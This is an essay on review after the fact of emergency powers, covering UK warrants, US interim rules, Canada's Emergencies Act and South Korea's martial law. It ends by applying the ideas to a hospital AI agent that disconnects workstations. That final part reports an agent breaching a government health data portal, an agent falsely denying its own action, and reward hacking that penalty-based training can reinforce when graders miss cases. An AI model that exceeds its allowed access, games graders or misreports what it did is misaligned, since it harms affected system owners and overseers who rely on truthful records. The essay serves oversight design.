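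Regulations made in the pandemic also extended the three-day limit to nine working days, according to IPCO's *Coronavirus Act 2020*. The decision on a warrant issued on a Friday could then come 13 days later, when a short operation might already be over. In April 2021, the government suspended the power to extend the limit.

IPCO's inspectors rely heavily on agencies to report their own mistakes, and this has worked better than one might expect. After MI5, the domestic security service, failed to cut its access to one hidden camera on time, it checked its other cases and found ten more in which cameras had run too long or an authorization had continued after its purpose ended. MI5's recorded errors involving large sets of personal data rose from 43 in 2023 to 113 in 2024, mainly because it had begun to audit staff searches more closely, so a rising error count can be a sign of better review.

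In 2023 the UK foreign secretary refused to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first refusal by any public authority. The commissioner challenged the refusal and received the documents in September 2024. The home secretary, who issues many of the warrants under review, also sets the budget of the commissioner's office, and cut it by about 4 percent for 2025–26 while applications were increasing. Judges can decide each case independently and still rely on the people they review for documents and staff.

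### Rules first, comments later

American agencies normally publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before it takes effect. They can skip this step for "good cause", such as a natural disaster, and ask for comments afterwards. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that agencies published no proposal for about 35 percent of the 568 major rules they issued from 2003 to 2010.

Agencies often did not respond to comments submitted after they had issued a rule. A rule on pre-existing medical conditions under the 2010 health care law drew 4,627 comments but no official response, according to The Regulatory Review's *GAO Calls on Agencies to Respond to All Comments*. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), as quoted in Compliance Week, called the chance to comment "meaningless" without a response. It recommended that the White House budget office encourage agencies to reply, but the office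 preferred to decide case by case. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined 116 major rules that agencies issued in this way between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies invited comments on 115 of them, compared with 63 percent of the rules in the earlier study, and received comments on 109. They later reissued 52 as final rules and discussed the comments in 49 of those. They never issued final rules for the other 64, or 55 percent, so GAO couldn't tell whether they had considered the comments.

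Some of the 64 were probably pandemic measures that ended before a final version was worth writing. Even so, an interim rule stays in force if the agency does nothing, and the agency reviews its own work. Commenters can supply facts and embarrass the agency, but they have to go to court to stop the rule.

The figures also give some support to Posner and Vermeule, who reject the idea that emergency measures only ever accumulate. Before the pandemic, agencies issued between three and ten major rules a year without first proposing them. They issued 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, but by 2023 the number was back in its earlier range.

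### Canada's long review

Canada's government used its Emergencies Act for the first time on 14 February 2022, against protesters who had blocked border crossings and filled central Ottawa with trucks. The measures banned certain protests and required banks to freeze accounts without a judge's authorization. The government ended the emergency after nine days.

The act requires a public inquiry after every use. Judge Paul Rouleau led the inquiry into this use, with access to cabinet papers, though the government withheld the legal advice it had relied on. In February 2023 he concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold. In January 2024 a Federal Court judge, Richard Mosley, concluded the opposite. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld Mosley's ruling in *2026 FCA 6* (2026), almost four years after the protests. It found that the government had not shown reasonable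 grounds to believe that national security was threatened or that existing laws couldn't resolve the situation. It also found that the measures had violated the rights to free expression and protection from unreasonable searches.

The appeal judges relied on what ministers could have known at the time, which fairly answers the government's complaint that judges were using "20/20 hindsight". Canada's intelligence service had not found a threat to national security, meadowlakeNOW reported. Officials had asked for a second assessment, but the government invoked the act before that assessment was ready.

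The accounts had been unfrozen for almost two years when the first court ruled, so the judgment couldn't end the harm. Its main effect would be on the next government that considers using the act. Even that effect is unsettled, because the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, in *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*.

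The inquiry and the courts were still useful, because ministers had to testify in public and Canadians now know which assessments the government had when it acted. But a minister who cared only about staying in office would have had little to fear from a final judgment that might take five years.

### Six hours in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. A military decree then banned political activity, including that of the National Assembly. Under the constitution, however, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it. Members climbed fences to get past the police, and staff blocked doorways with furniture while soldiers broke in through windows. At about 1 a.m., members voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later.

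South Korea's rule left it to the president's opponents to find a majority, as Article 48 had in Weimar Germany. When the Reichstag annulled an emergency decree there, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag. But the South Korean opposition already held a majority, and the president has had no power to dissolve the National Assembly since 1987.

Punishment came more slowly. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a trial court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and his former defence minister to 30 years.

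Dyzenhaus's side can claim this as a success for law, since everyone knew how many votes were needed and what had to follow. Posner and Vermeule's side can answer that the legal text didn't get anyone past the fence. The Constitutional Court itself credited citizens who resisted and soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Both sides seem right. People knew from the rule what to try to achieve, but without those citizens and soldiers, 190 members might not have reached the chamber, and 40 fewer votes would have left the demand short of a majority.

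The threat of punishment had not deterred Yoon. In 1996, South Korean courts convicted two former presidents for a 1979 coup and the violent crackdown that followed, but both received pardons the next year. Yoon may have expected a pardon too, or he may have expected to win. If a leader believes that success will prevent any review, *d* and *s* are both close to zero, however severe the legal penalty.

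### What made the difference

| Review | Time from the act to the decision | Who decided | What the decision could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's martial law | About 2.5 hours | An assembly the president couldn't dissolve | It ended martial law |
| British urgent warrants | Up to three working days | Judges | They can stop the surveillance and have material destroyed |
| Lincoln's military measures | Almost four months | A Congress at war | Very little, with the army already in the field |
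| US interim rules | No deadline | The agency that wrote the rule | The rule, if the agency chose to revisit it |
| Canada's emergency | 23 months to the first ruling | Independent courts | Only how governments use the act in future |

In review after the fact, neither speed nor independence seems to make up for a lack of the other. Canada's judges were at least as independent as South Korea's legislators and had a far better record of the facts, but they couldn't end the emergency because it was already over. American agencies can act on comments within weeks but often have no reason to. Five cases can't establish a general law, though, and South Korea had several advantages at once.

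The need for a full record varies more. The harder the facts are to observe, the more a reviewer needs evidence that the person under review did not select. South Korea's legislators had almost no documents, but anyone could see that there was no war or uprising. A British commissioner can't observe whether a suspect is about to import drugs and has to trust the application.

Review after the fact helps only if it comes while the harm can still be stopped or reversed, and that period can be much shorter than the legal deadline. Three working days is quick for a surveillance operation that will run for months, but too late for a nurse who needs a drug chart tonight.

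### Reviewing an agent

An AI agent has nothing to lose, so *L* is zero for the agent. Review has to constrain the agent in other ways, and it also has to constrain the people who deploy it.

The hospital can undo what the agent did if somebody reviews it in time. It can also change the permission within minutes, for example by removing the pharmacy's machines from the list the agent may disconnect.

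Retraining is usually up to the company that makes the model. A correction that works reaches every copy at once, unlike a disciplinary hearing in a civil service. But training with penalties must also meet the deterrence condition. Suppose a training program gives 1 point for finishing a task by improper means and takes away 3 points if a grader notices. If the grader notices one time in five, the improper method still earns 0.4 points on average, so training will reinforce it. A penalty above 5 points would reverse that, but it would also strengthen the reward for improper methods that the grader can't see. The hospital should therefore keep every improper disconnection as a test case and run it again on each new version of the model.

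Review after the fact can still deter people and companies. Suppose the hospital saves $200,000 a year by using a loose trigger in place of night staff. If a regulator would find out with probability *d* = 0.2 and then punish with probability *s* = 0.1, the fine would have to exceed $10 million. A charge that follows automatically from the log would be easier to impose. If the security team must pay the affected ward from its own budget for every wrong disconnection, *d* and *s* are both close to 1, and the charge need only exceed what the team gains from each one. The log must then be one that neither the team nor the agent can tamper with.

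OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 show how late notice can weaken reviews of agents. In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". During those months the government could not check what the agent had reached or decide whether to warn anyone. OpenAI could review its agent's actions, but the people affected could not. Notice should therefore go to the owner of any system an agent touches, as well as to the agent's principal. If the hospital's agent cuts off a supplier's equipment, the supplier should receive the same alert as the technician.

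In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had falsely denied something it had done, according to ABC News. A reviewer therefore can't safely treat an agent's account as the record, although one case doesn't show how often agents make false denials. The hospital's network switches keep their own log of which machines lost their connection and when. A reviewer should start from that log and read the agent's explanation afterwards, if at all.

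### A sampling plan for the hospital

A technician can check each disconnection the next morning if there are only a dozen in a quarter. But the agent may disconnect up to 20 workstations a night, or up to 1,800 in a 90-night quarter. Reviewing 1,800 disconnections at 20 minutes each would take 600 hours. Reviewing a random sample of 150 would take 50 hours.

Suppose 2 percent of the disconnections are improper, meaning that the agent broke the rule, for example by cutting off a machine in use for a patient without asking. The chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one of them is about

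$$1-(1-0.02)^n.$$

For 150 disconnections that is 95.2 percent. (It is slightly higher, about 96 percent, when the sample comes from only 1,800.) To reach 95 percent at other rates, the hospital would need these samples:

| Share of disconnections that are improper | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognizes every improper disconnection in the sample. If the reviewer recognizes only half, the chance of finding one in a sample of 150 falls to 78 percent. If the reviewer does no better than the testers in Anthropic's study, who stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, the chance is about one in three. The hospital can measure how many the reviewer recognizes by planting cases in the sample, as it can for the technician's approvals.

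A sample this size will usually show that a problem exists but miss any particular instance of it. If 2 percent of disconnections are improper, the quarter contains 36 improper ones, each with a one-in-twelve chance of being in the sample. If a person caused one of them on purpose, and one finding in ten led to punishment, the penalty would have to exceed 120 times the gain to deter them. The hospital can therefore use the sample to learn whether the rule needs changing, but not to deter people from breaking it.

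The hospital has to sample individual disconnections rather than whole nights. If all 36 improper disconnections happened on two nights after a faulty update, a review of eight randomly chosen nights would include at least one of those two only about 17 percent of the time, even though it could cover up to 160 disconnections. Someone outside the security team should draw the sample after the quarter ends, so that nobody knows beforehand which cases will be reviewed.

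If the reviewer finds nothing improper in 150 cases, the true rate of improper cases could plausibly be as high as 2 percent. If the reviewer finds three, the rate could be from about 0.4 to 5.7 percent. In a hospital, three improper cases should be enough to suspend the part of the rule that produced them while someone finds out why.

Random sampling also can't replace prompt review where a mistake could hurt a patient. The technician on call should look at every disconnection in intensive care or the night pharmacy as soon as the alert arrives, while reconnecting the machine would still help. For the quarterly sample, the reviewer should see only the information the detector and the agent had that night and write down whether the disconnection was proper before learning whether there was an intruder. Otherwise the reviewer will judge the decision by whether the machine turned out to be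 compromised, rather than by whether the evidence justified disconnecting it.
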